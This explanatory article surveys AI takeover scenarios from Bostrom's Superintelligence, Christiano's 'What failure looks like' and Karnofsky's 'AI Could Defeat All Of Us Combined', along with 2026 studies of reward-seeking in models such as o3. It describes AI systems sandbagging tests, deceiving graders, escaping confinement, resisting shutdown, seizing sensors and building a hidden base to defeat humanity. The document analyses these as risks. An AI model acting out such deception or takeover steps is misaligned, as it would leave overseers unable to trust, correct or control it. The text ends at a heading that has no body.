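# AI takeover scenarios after Bostrom's Superintelligence: Christiano and Karnofsky

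## Bostrom's four-phase takeover and what it assumes

In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals that people would not endorse come to make the most consequential decisions, and people cannot reverse this. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the best-known route to takeover, in which a single AI improves itself until it far surpasses humanity, prepares in secret and then seizes control. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the philanthropic funder Holden Karnofsky later described routes to a similar outcome that do not require several of Bostrom's assumptions.

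Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford when he wrote *Superintelligence*. By superintelligence he means, roughly, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. He discusses how people might build such a system, why the default result could be human extinction, and what might prevent it. He says superintelligence seems somewhat likely to arrive this century, but doesn't claim that it is close. Bill Gates and Elon Musk both recommended the book. In a journal review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Miles Brundage (2015) thought Bostrom had refuted the view that people could go on ignoring the risk, but had not settled whether one AI could rapidly get ahead of everyone else.

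### Why an AI would want power

Bostrom's takeover story begins with a superintelligence that already aims to take over. He defends that premise separately, with two claims. Under the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant system's only final goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different final goals still have reason to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. For example, the system calculating pi could produce more digits if it had more computers and if humans didn't switch it off.

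A system like this is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Later writers distinguish two ways this can happen. In outer misalignment, the system pursues its training objective, but that objective does not capture what people want. For example, Bostrom describes an AI with the goal "make us smile" that paralyzes people's facial muscles into permanent grins. In inner misalignment, the system learns a goal that differs from its training objective. For example, if developers reward a game-playing program for reaching a coin that is always at the right end of the level during training, the program may learn to go right, and it will then run past the coin when someone moves it.

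### The six cognitive superpowers

Bostrom thinks familiar measures of intelligence are useless for predicting what a superintelligence could do. Even if we knew that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could accomplish. He therefore lists six tasks that matter in a contest for control, and says that a system has a "superpower" if it sufficiently excels at one of them.

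| Superpower | Skill | Use in a takeover | Whom the AI must outdo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving AI systems, including itself | Raising its own intelligence and acquiring missing skills | The rest of civilization combined |
| Strategizing | Planning and forecasting toward distant goals | Overcoming intelligent opposition | Strategic rivals |
| Social manipulation | Modeling and persuading people | Recruiting helpers, talking its way out of confinement, swaying governments | The people it tries to influence |
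| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Stealing money and computing power, hijacking infrastructure or military robots | Computer security experts |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technology, such as biotechnology | Creating weapons and surveillance systems | The rest of civilization combined |
| Economic productivity | Doing valuable intellectual work | Earning money to buy influence and hardware | The rest of civilization combined |

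To have a superpower in intelligence amplification, technology research or economic productivity, an AI must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. For the other three superpowers, Bostrom compares the AI with its rivals and targets. He concludes that at most one agent can hold a given superpower at any time, so the picture of a single dominant system comes partly from his definitions.

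An AI need not start with all six skills. If it is good enough at improving intelligence, it can give itself the others, including social skills. If it is good enough at strategy, it can position itself to be the system that human programmers choose to improve.

### The four phases

The first phase, pre-criticality, looks like ordinary research. Scientists create a seed AI, an early AI able to improve its own design. Human programmers do most of the work at the start, and the AI gradually takes over more of it. Bostrom imagines that AI already drives cars and trains and operates military robots. It sometimes makes fatal mistakes, but smarter versions make fewer of them, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Those who predicted disaster have repeatedly been wrong, and large industries and many scientific careers depend on further progress. The seed AI also behaves well in its sandbox,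 a closed environment for testing. All of this makes it hard to argue for halting the project.

Recursive self-improvement begins when the AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. Each improvement now also improves the thing that makes the improvements. The result is an intelligence explosion: rapid growth in AI ability, driven by AI improving AI. Bostrom calls the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it the takeoff, and he expresses its speed as a ratio:

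$$\text{Rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the skilled design effort that goes into the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. In one worked example, human researchers supply a constant effort $c$, while recalcitrance falls in proportion to $1/I$ as the system's capability $I$ rises. Capability then grows according to $dI/dt = cI$, and Bostrom picks $c$ so that capability doubles every 18 months. If the system adds its own effort, equal to $I$, the equation becomes $dI/dt = (c + I)I$. Once the system contributes as much as the humans do, capability doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and the formula goes to infinity at 18 months.

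Physical limits would intervene before then, and Bostrom offers the example only as an illustration. The result depends heavily on the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant and the AI supplies all the effort, the same reasoning gives only exponential growth, which could be fast or slow.

How much people notice in this phase depends on how long it lasts. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and could be over before anyone outside the project notices. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. Insiders would know about it and might keep it secret, but a watchful government would have time to nationalize the project or shut it down. A slow takeoff, over decades or centuries, would leave time for public debate and treaties. Bostrom considered a slow takeoff less likely than the other two, though he did not rule it out.

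The AI is strongly superintelligent by the start of covert preparation. It makes a long-term plan, which may require it to hide its abilities and goals, and it might fail some tests on purpose. If its developers keep it on an isolated computer, it can get online by persuading them to connect it to the internet or by finding a security hole. It can then earn or steal money, buy computing power and hire people who don't know whom they are working for.

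Bostrom borrows a concrete takeover scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. An AI works out how to design proteins that perform chosen functions and emails the matching DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes DNA to order. It then pays or tricks someone into mixing the mailed vials. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which builds better machines. The design work is beyond present human ability, but Bostrom points out that people already deceive strangers online every day.

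Throughout this phase, people see a helpful system that passes its tests. Bostrom calls the eventual switch from cooperation to attack the treacherous turn. Friendly and unfriendly AIs both have reason to behave well in the sandbox, because good behavior gets them out, so people can't use the tests to tell them apart. Inspecting the AI's internal workings might not help either, since a sufficiently smart AI would expect the inspection and adjust its thinking. This is a strong reply to anyone who trusts testing alone, but it has the awkward consequence that no amount of good behavior could ever count much against Bostrom's fear.

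Overt implementation starts when the AI is strong enough that it no longer needs secrecy. It might open with a "strike" that kills everyone, using a weapon it has developed and spread in advance. Bostrom's example is a self-replicating device, scattered too thinly for anyone to detect, whose descendants release nerve gas worldwide at a set time. People would see the danger too late to respond. If the AI were certain that nobody could interfere, it might not attack at all. It could cover the Earth's surface with solar panels, reactors and computing facilities, and humanity would die from the loss of its habitat.

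### What the scenario assumes

Bostrom describes the concrete details as "unknowable and intended for illustration only". The four phases are one of several scenarios in the book. Its chapter on multipolar scenarios, in which there are many AIs, covers wages, life in an automated economy and the chance that a single power might still emerge later. The four phases rest on six assumptions, but a takeover might not need all of them.

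1. **One system gets far ahead.** Its lead must amount to a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let its holder dominate the rest of the world. Bostrom looked at six technology races of the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to missiles with multiple warheads, and found that the nearest follower trailed by anything from one month to five years. He argues that a modest lead could be enough. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months of gradual progress and three of explosive growth. A project with a six-month head start would finish three months before its rival even reached the explosive part. The economist Robin Hanson, whose objection Brundage reports, doubts that such gaps would open. Intelligence, on Hanson's view, consists of many separate mental skills, and no single project could improve them all much faster than the rest of the world does.

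2. **It does so fast, by improving itself.** Speed matters to Bostrom mainly because it widens the gap between the leader and everyone else. Brundage also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology strongly speeds its progress. If effort in general buys so little, an AI that adds its own effort to its developers' might not set off an explosion.

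3. **It becomes superintelligent.** By the end of the second phase the AI vastly exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also in Brundage's review, suggested that AI might instead hit a wall of complexity and end up about as smart as people, with faster access to more knowledge. Bostrom himself allows that a large enough number of human-like minds could have the economic productivity superpower while lacking the strategizing one.

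4. **It hides its aims and follows a long-range plan.** Bostrom's own text loosens this assumption somewhat. He describes an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy, which it sincerely pursues by being useful. One day it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do the job better. There was no deception up to that point, although the AI might well keep its new idea to itself until nobody could stop it.

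5. **There is a distinct moment of attack.** Here too Bostrom mentions alternatives. An AI could gain power by hijacking political processes, manipulating financial markets or biasing the flow of information. He sets these routes aside as perhaps needlessly slow for a machine that could build its own infrastructure.

6. **The world around it is still much like today's.** In this story AI is already common in transport and war, so "today's" needs some stretching. But people still run the institutions, and no other AI is anywhere near strong enough to resist the leader or bargain with it.

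### Does more intelligence bring more power?

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that an AI might become vastly more intelligent than people without becoming vastly more powerful. His argument comes from a review of the book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 post for an online reading group. Bostrom traces humanity's dominance to a fairly small increase in mental ability over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom also compares a superintelligence beside us to a human beside a far simpler animal. Davis suggests that the better comparison may be an elephant beside a mouse, since the elephant has a much larger brain but doesn't control the mouse's world.

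Bostrom has a fairly good answer to the elephant example. In his account, power does not rise smoothly with brain size. Humans gained theirs because their extra faculties let knowledge and technology build up over generations, which elephants cannot do. An AI could start by absorbing much of what people have written, then add to that knowledge faster than people can. It also helps his case that his list of superpowers concerns success at practical tasks. A system that scored very well on tests but could not persuade, plan or invent better than its opponents would have none of them.

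The second answer still leaves Bostrom to show that an intelligence explosion would produce superpowers, if these are by definition the abilities that win, and Davis can doubt that it would. One member of the reading group observed that the huge growth in human capabilities over the past 20,000 years came from culture, not from changes in human intelligence. Raw intelligence may therefore give less power than Bostrom suggests. But another comment in the same discussion weakens Davis's objection, because if people became powerful by storing and sharing knowledge, a machine that did this much better could become very powerful too. Bostrom notes elsewhere in the book that a billion copies of an AI program could pool everything they had learned in the past hour.

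## Christiano's "What failure looks like": losing control to systems in everyday use

Christiano's 2019 online post *What failure looks like* describes people gradually losing control of many AI systems that do ordinary jobs in companies, police forces and armies. He thinks the "stereotyped image" of AI catastrophe is probably wrong. In that image, a powerful and malicious AI takes its creators by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, much as in Bostrom's four phases.

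Christiano's post describes what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. In the comments, he said his median expectation was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. With a fast enough takeoff, AI would become dangerous before it had spread through society, and his expectations would move back toward the stereotyped image. He thinks the same basic problems would then arise inside one AI lab instead of across the world.

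### Part I: You get what you measure

Machine learning works largely by trying many things and keeping what scores well, so it suits goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages on him and see which ones work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether his vote helped create the society he wants. When a goal is hard to measure like this, people use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about.

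One of Christiano's proxies is reported crime. Suppose a city puts an AI system in charge of its police and scores the system on how few crimes residents report. At first the system sends patrols to streets where burglars are likely to strike, which reduces both burglaries and reports.

Once the easy gains run out, the system finds that reports also fall when officers tell victims that an investigation would be slow and pointless. Its score is the same whether a burglary never happened or the victim never reported it, so the proxy can improve without any fall in crime. Christiano expects law enforcement to eventually hide its failures, suppress complaints and manipulate citizens into feeling safe.

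People notice and patch the measure. The city surveys residents about crimes they have suffered and adds the results to the score. Christiano accepts that repairs like this will work for a while.

But the city keeps getting more complicated, and eventually no official understands the police system well enough to spot the next loophole. So the city trains another AI system to find loopholes. It has to score the new system on a proxy too, perhaps officials' confidence in the crime figures, and the new system can then do well by reassuring them. By this stage, a serious reform would also lower the scores of many other systems, and Christiano expects their combined efforts to work against the reform.

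No single day in this story marks the loss of control. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but they can't say what to change. Experts disagree about whether things are going well, partly because people are getting richer and partly because the trouble resembles ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that sharply slows its adoption of AI falls behind economically and militarily.

People chased bad targets long before AI, so Christiano has to explain why AI would make the problem worse. He argues that machine learning can search through far more strategies than people can, while human reasoning improves slowly. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he adds that AI systems may know their own fields better than any person, think faster and be very numerous. People who deploy an AI system today often have to understand the field where it will work, but if AI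 takes over deployment as well, that understanding may also disappear.

### Later versions of the story

Christiano wrote a fuller version of Part I in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). He deliberately assumed that alignment is harder and society more competent than he expects, and that inner misalignment is a surprisingly small problem. In the story, AI systems run factories, investments and weapons programs. People can no longer judge the systems' plans, so they judge the results instead.

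The early failures are easy to fix. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, so people start to penalize gains that later prove fraudulent. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupted communications make everything look fine, so people add satellites and other independent checks. After many such fixes, machines build and maintain the sensors. An inspector can't tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI. Some AI auditors always find nothing wrong, and others, trained to be more skeptical, always report a problem they can't explain to a human.

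Eventually the machines seize the sensors and data centers, replace the incoming data with readings that always look good, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Their training rewarded them for making things look good, and controlling the sensors lets them do that forever, so none of them needed a secret goal to act this way.

The violent ending of the 2021 story doesn't fit well with Christiano's 2019 comment that inner misalignment is the only reason to worry about an AI killing everyone. He considered the story fairly unlikely, though, and he assumed that only about three years separate a "kind of weird" world from explosive change. He thought the story would be far less scary if progress were much slower, since people would have time to solve the problems.

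Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if every AI system followed its instructions. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. If AI supplies the revenue and staffs the security forces, that reason weakens. Something similar already happens in states that rely on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

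A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but this may only move the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore disagree with Christiano about the remedy, since they think solving intent alignment for individual systems would not be enough. Their scenario also requires AI to keep displacing people for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, describes uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption of such accounts. A long stall in AI would give voters and governments a chance to regain influence.

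### Part II: Why training might produce influence-seekers

The failure in Part I could happen without any AI seeking power. Part II is about influence-seeking systems, which try to keep and expand their own power, including control of money, institutions or weapons. Christiano compares them to corrupt bureaucrats and to companies obsessed with growth. His argument that training could produce influence-seeking systems has five premises.

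1. Training searches through a huge number of policies, meaning ways of choosing what to do, and keeps those that score well. As AI improves, the search will reach policies that understand the world in detail and adapt their behavior to achieve goals.
2. Influence-seeking policies would also score well. A system that wants power has good reason to perform well in training, because people give responsibility to systems that perform well.
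3. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the goal that developers intend is a narrow target. The search may therefore come across influence-seekers more often than systems that simply want what developers want.
4. Tests for good behavior reward seeming good, so a system that wants power has reason to pass them, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.
5. Suppression works only while the suppressor understands more than the system does. Once AI systems can outthink people, other AI systems have to do the policing, and training could make those influence-seeking too.

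Bostrom used his instrumental convergence thesis, that many different goals would give a system reason to seek power, to predict what a superintelligence would do. Christiano uses it to guess how often training will produce a power-seeker, for which it is weaker evidence. Training does not pick goals at random, so the number of dangerous goals doesn't determine how often training will produce one.

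Christiano raises a version of this problem himself. Because training modifies successful policies gradually, a system might learn to do roughly the right thing while it is still too simple to benefit from seeking influence, and later training would build on that start. But if its understanding of the intended goal is still imperfect when it becomes more sophisticated, a small increase in influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a small improvement in that understanding. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He finds it "very plausible" that they would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

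### A crash or a quiet loss of authority

At first, influence-seeking systems gain power by being useful, such as by making money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice. Now and then one fails badly. For example, an automated company disappears with its customers' money, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists attempts to shut it down. Such a failure could be a warning shot, a small or medium-sized disaster that alerts people to a larger danger. Christiano worries that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one.

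The danger is greatest once society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Before that point, an influence-seeking system does best by cooperating. From then on, it may do better by preparing to hold power after the existing order has collapsed. Christiano thinks the collapse would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock causes a few systems to malfunction. This pushes other systems into conditions unlike those of their training, and they malfunction too, while frightened people make things worse.

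Much of this could happen by accident, without any AI aiming for it. Christiano thinks it would differ from an ordinary disaster because it would leave behind powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably couldn't get rid of. He doesn't specify which systems would have to fail, or whether AI would already need to control armies or power grids, so it is hard to say how close any real society is to the danger point.

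He also describes a loss of control with no visible catastrophe. A military leader issues an order, and the automated forces do not carry it out. The leader's attempts to respond depend on the same automated systems. Human officials keep their titles but no longer control their institutions.

### The debate under the post

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, objected that Christiano's wording misled readers about how these stories end. A Vox article had left the impression that no robot armies seize control in them. On Shulman's reading, AI systems end up controlling the world's effective military force, and even a united humanity could not win back control.

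Christiano largely agreed. He said control of the military was a central example of what he meant by "influence", and his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" understated the outcome. He still expected people to lose before AI could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a straightforward war. He also conceded that Part I could be brief, with a robot takeover following perhaps about a year later. Shulman doubted that the in-between state would last at all. He argued that fairly well-aligned AI would help people build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, and that if people had lost the power to undo it, they would go on to lose nearly everything.

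Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned why influence-seekers would want a crash. He argued that the most powerful systems have the most to lose in a crash, so they should police each other and make society more robust. He compared them to today's heads of government, who could cause chaos if they all launched coups at once but have little reason to.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied that a catastrophe might be a faster or surer way for AI systems to gain power. They might expect people to organize and take back control, or see a chance to grab human property in the confusion. They might not need to coordinate tightly. During China's warlord era, many military commanders seized power for themselves around the same time. Ngo answered that the outcome depends on how power is distributed. Coordinating a catastrophe against the opposition of other systems looks difficult if each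 AI system has about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each has as much as a country. By the end of the exchange, he mostly doubted that things would go wrong in this particular way. Dai pointed out that AI systems confident of winning eventually might leave people alone for now, which he considered almost as bad in the long run.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected people to solve even Part I by default. Part I seemed to him to assume that human reasoning stays as powerful as it is now, although people could use AI to strengthen it. Christiano's 2021 story suggests a possible answer. In it, people have superb AI tutors and are better educated than ever, but their understanding still grows far too slowly to keep up with the automated economy. Whether that would happen depends on how fast the economy changes, so Shah's objection is strongest if takeoff is slow.

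### What training rewards: evidence from 2026

Researchers can now test parts of the argument about training. Much of their work concerns reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) will reward and acts accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates this from reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward through actions its designers didn't intend. An AI that spins in circles to collect points in a boat-racing game is reward hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of a grader. A model that avoids cheating only because it expects the grader to catch it is reward-seeking, even though it behaves well.

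A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers used training instead of prompts because a model might disbelieve the same claims in a prompt or recognize them as a test.

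They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that scores well. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
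|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as when it believed the grader wanted the task finished. It became far more honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. On 14 coding tests, Højmark and colleagues also found that later versions sided more with the grader on style, such as which quotation marks to use, though the trend varied from test to test. In a separate experiment, they compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with versions that others had trained to reward hack. The original model shifted toward the grader's preferences by an average of 33 percentage points, and the reward-hacking versions by 86.

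These results support Christiano's claim that a policy can score well for reasons developers did not intend, and they suggest that more training can strengthen those reasons. They also fit his claim about tests, since a model that tries to please graders could do well on a safety test for that reason. However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

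Wanting a good grade is also different from wanting power. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, which would be closer to the police system in Part I. Or it might seek approval to avoid modification and gain influence later, as Christiano's influence-seekers do. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish these motives, so the premise that many goals lead to influence-seeking remains untested.

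Other researchers have studied why a trait spreads during training. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and they check it across several training setups.

Variety in training may favor reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards helps on every kind of puzzle, while a trick for one kind helps only on that kind. In the toy mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. The boundary of the region where it dominates is roughly a straight line when variety and the initial rate of reward-seeking are both on logarithmic scales. This weakens Christiano's reassuring point about gradual training, because early good behavior might not last. But Geodesic's *toy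 models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrate a rich-get-richer effect, in which behavior that is already common becomes more common. Developers might therefore keep good behavior dominant by instilling it before heavy reinforcement learning.

The framework of van der Weij and colleagues fits Christiano's picture of training as a process that makes some traits more common, though it does not by itself show that influence-seeking is one of them. Influence-seeking might help in every environment, as reward-seeking does, but it would have to compete with plain reward-seeking, which can earn the same score without a longer-term plan.

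The premise about suppression is the hardest to test in advance because it concerns systems that understand more than their overseers. Højmark and colleagues could plant false beliefs in o3 and watch what it did, but Christiano expects people to lose that kind of advantage.

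## Karnofsky's argument that numbers could replace superintelligence

Christiano's premise about suppression and Bostrom's four phases both concern AI that can outthink its overseers. Karnofsky dropped that requirement in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat all of humanity if they coordinated to do so. He used "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, not subtly misleading people.

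Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. He asks who would win and leaves the AIs' motives for later. He thinks it matters who would win, even without a motive, because very few things could end civilization if they tried. He thinks the danger would remain even if AIs never gained Bostrom's cognitive superpowers, though he doesn't dispute that one might.

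### Cotra on why AIs might attack

Ajeya Cotra, then Karnofsky's colleague, tried to supply the missing motive in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She assumes that AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that human feedback on many kinds of tasks is enough to train an AI that can do scientific research by itself, and that the companies work hard to make their models behave well in everyday use but take only obvious precautions against a takeover. She concludes that a takeover would be more likely than not under these assumptions, though she doesn't claim that companies will be so reckless.

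In Cotra's story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex. The people who grade Alex make mistakes, so it sometimes scores higher by telling them what they want to hear than by being honest. Alex understands how its training works, and it learns to always look safe while deceiving its graders when that raises its score. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on research, and the world changes too fast for people to follow. At that point Alex can get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by pleasing people. If Alex has some other goal, power would help with that too. People might catch an early attempt and penalize it, but the penalty could teach Alex to be more patient.

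Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided more with its grader later in training, which fits the first half of Cotra's story. The step from pleasing a grader to overthrowing it is still a prediction. The AIs in the story are all copies of one model, which suggests why they might cooperate. But copies that each want a high reward for themselves do not necessarily want the same outcome.

### How many AIs could there be?

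Karnofsky's example starts with the first human-level AI, meaning one that can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do. He assumes that training this AI costs far more than running it. Once training is over, the developer can use the same amount of computing power to run a very large number of copies. Counting in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, he gets:

$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{FLOP to train the AI}}{10^{14}\ \text{FLOP per second to run one copy}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds of running time}$$

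A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million copies running for a year. The copies would equal about 6% of the world's roughly 5 billion people of working age, and they would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one. These headcounts understate the copies' labor in one respect, because a copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000.

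Both computing figures are based on Cotra's earlier "biological anchors" report, which uses comparisons with the human brain and other biological systems to estimate how much computing power advanced AI will need. Karnofsky chose figures that suit an early arrival of human-level AI, around 2036, rather than her central estimates. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in her central estimate. With her central estimate for running a copy, the same 10³⁰ FLOP gives only 30 million copy-years, or 0.6% of the working-age population. Karnofsky notes that using her central estimates throughout would raise his total, because the AI would then also take much more computing power to train.

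Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, gives a more recent estimate based on existing hardware. It compares the amount of text OpenAI's models could process in a day with the amount a human worker processes by reading, thinking and writing. It estimates that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million, but only for tasks that AI could already do. Epoch AI also tried dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the brain's, which is closer to Karnofsky's method.

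| Estimate | Cost of running one AI worker | Number of AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's example | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 300 million for a year |
| The same, at ten times the running cost | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 30 million for a year |
| Epoch AI, from text processed | Based on words and software tasks | 7 million |
| Epoch AI, from the brain | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 100,000 |

OpenAI has only a small part of the world's hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips, a standard Nvidia model. The estimate of 7 million workers assumed that OpenAI was using about 480,000 of these to run its models. If every AI chip in the world did the same work equally well, there would be about 290 million digital workers, which is close to Karnofsky's figure. These workers still could not do everything a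 person can.

### From population to power

Even 300 million AIs would not outnumber humanity, so Karnofsky's argument depends on their number growing. He expects each AI to have skills like those of an unusually well-paid person, such as a scientist, software engineer or financial trader. In his scenario, some AIs earn money to buy hardware that runs more AIs, while others look for ways to run AI with less computation.

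Karnofsky explained this "population explosion" further in Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), a podcast interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. If AIs find a way to run twice as efficiently, the same chips can run twice as many of them. If those AIs can then double the efficiency again, each increase in their number leads to another. Humans once had a similar loop, in which new ideas produced more resources and more resources produced more people. That loop ended a couple of centuries ago, when people stopped having more children as they got richer. Nothing similar would limit AIs, because anyone with money could buy hardware and run more copies.

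Karnofsky expects people themselves to give AIs much of the access they would need for a takeover. In his scenario, companies use AI in management, vehicles and factories because it is profitable, and armies may use it in drones. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together, much as revolutionaries avoid small uprisings that would fail. He cites Christiano's post as a more detailed look at this kind of scenario.

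The AIs' main weakness is that people could shut down or attack the places where most of the servers are. They therefore need what Karnofsky calls a headquarters, where they can safely run servers and factories. They might win over human allies with threats, lies or sincere promises of good treatment later, and the allies could rent the property. They might fool a company into believing that its servers were doing ordinary work, or make a deal with a government. From a safe base, they could keep growing, and build weapons or take control of other people's, until they had the military strength to defeat everyone else. People might hesitate to attack the base, as they would hesitate to attack many small countries today.

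### If people run only a few AIs

Out of caution, people might restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers. Karnofsky thinks this could be even more dangerous in many ways. He cites Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Unused computing power would be available everywhere, and one escaped AI could copy itself, recruit a few people and start earning money. To outsiders, the operation might look like an investment firm renting servers. With few other AIs around, it would have little competition for the hardware.

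This case is weaker than the first because the AI starts without an advantage in numbers. A single AI with human abilities would have to escape, hide and raise money in a world that had chosen to be careful. Many human criminals try something similar and get caught. Karnofsky relies on poor computer security, which he thinks gives a capable AI plenty of openings. Better security would weaken this case more than the one in which companies create hundreds of millions of AIs themselves.

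### Bodies, off switches and slow factories

Karnofsky argues that AIs could be dangerous even without bodies. He asks doubters to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization over the internet. He thinks we would have reason to worry, because they could make money, hire people and operate machines from a distance. But people on another planet would have their own food and power stations, whereas AIs depend on humans for electricity and chips. AIs that attacked before machines could supply these might destroy their own means of survival.

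Karnofsky accepts that the ability to switch off servers would make a takeover harder, but he argues that a large population of AIs would probably find a way to protect itself, and that people should not count on any single method of stopping it. This is plausible if the AIs already have a headquarters. Before then, an off switch could still work, so the outcome depends on how early people notice the danger and whether they are willing to give up the AIs' services.

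A large workforce might also take a long time to produce new weapons. Researchers now publish more than a hundred times as many articles a year as they did seventy years ago, yet scientific progress and economic growth have not clearly sped up to match. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production. More thinking can shorten such projects, but people or machines still have to build factories, run tests and fix what goes wrong. Governments could also hinder AIs that depended on hired helpers by freezing bank accounts and blocking supplies.

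This objection is strongest against an AI that starts with nothing. In Karnofsky's main case, AIs already help run factories and perhaps weapons, so they could take over existing equipment without inventing much. Extra effort also produces some progress. In many industries, prices fall fairly predictably as investment accumulates.

### Would rival AIs keep one another in check?

Many companies and governments will have AI, so one group's systems might stop another's. Karnofsky thinks this balance of power would not help if AIs in general had different goals from humans and were willing to work together. The outcome would then depend on how many AIs there were and what resources they had, compared with people. But someone who expects a balance of power doubts that AIs built by rivals would work together. Karnofsky mentions that AIs could email each other, which would let them communicate but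 wouldn't give them a reason to trust each other. They would still have to agree on a plan and on how to divide what they won.

Karnofsky's later remarks strengthen this objection. In 2023 he told Wiblin that safe AIs might keep dangerous ones in check by outnumbering them, as law-abiding people do with criminals. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from the difficulty of coordinating, especially among AIs at different companies. He still thought people would be in deep trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

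Large numbers of AIs could also help people. Karnofsky suggested in 2025 that if people could make takeover very hard while AI was roughly at human level, they might get millions of person-years of useful work out of it within months, including research on making later systems safe. He put the odds of things going well at about even, though he thought people were handling AI almost as badly as possible. By then he worked at Anthropic, the AI company his wife helped found, so he had a financial stake in one of the companies he was discussing.

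### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

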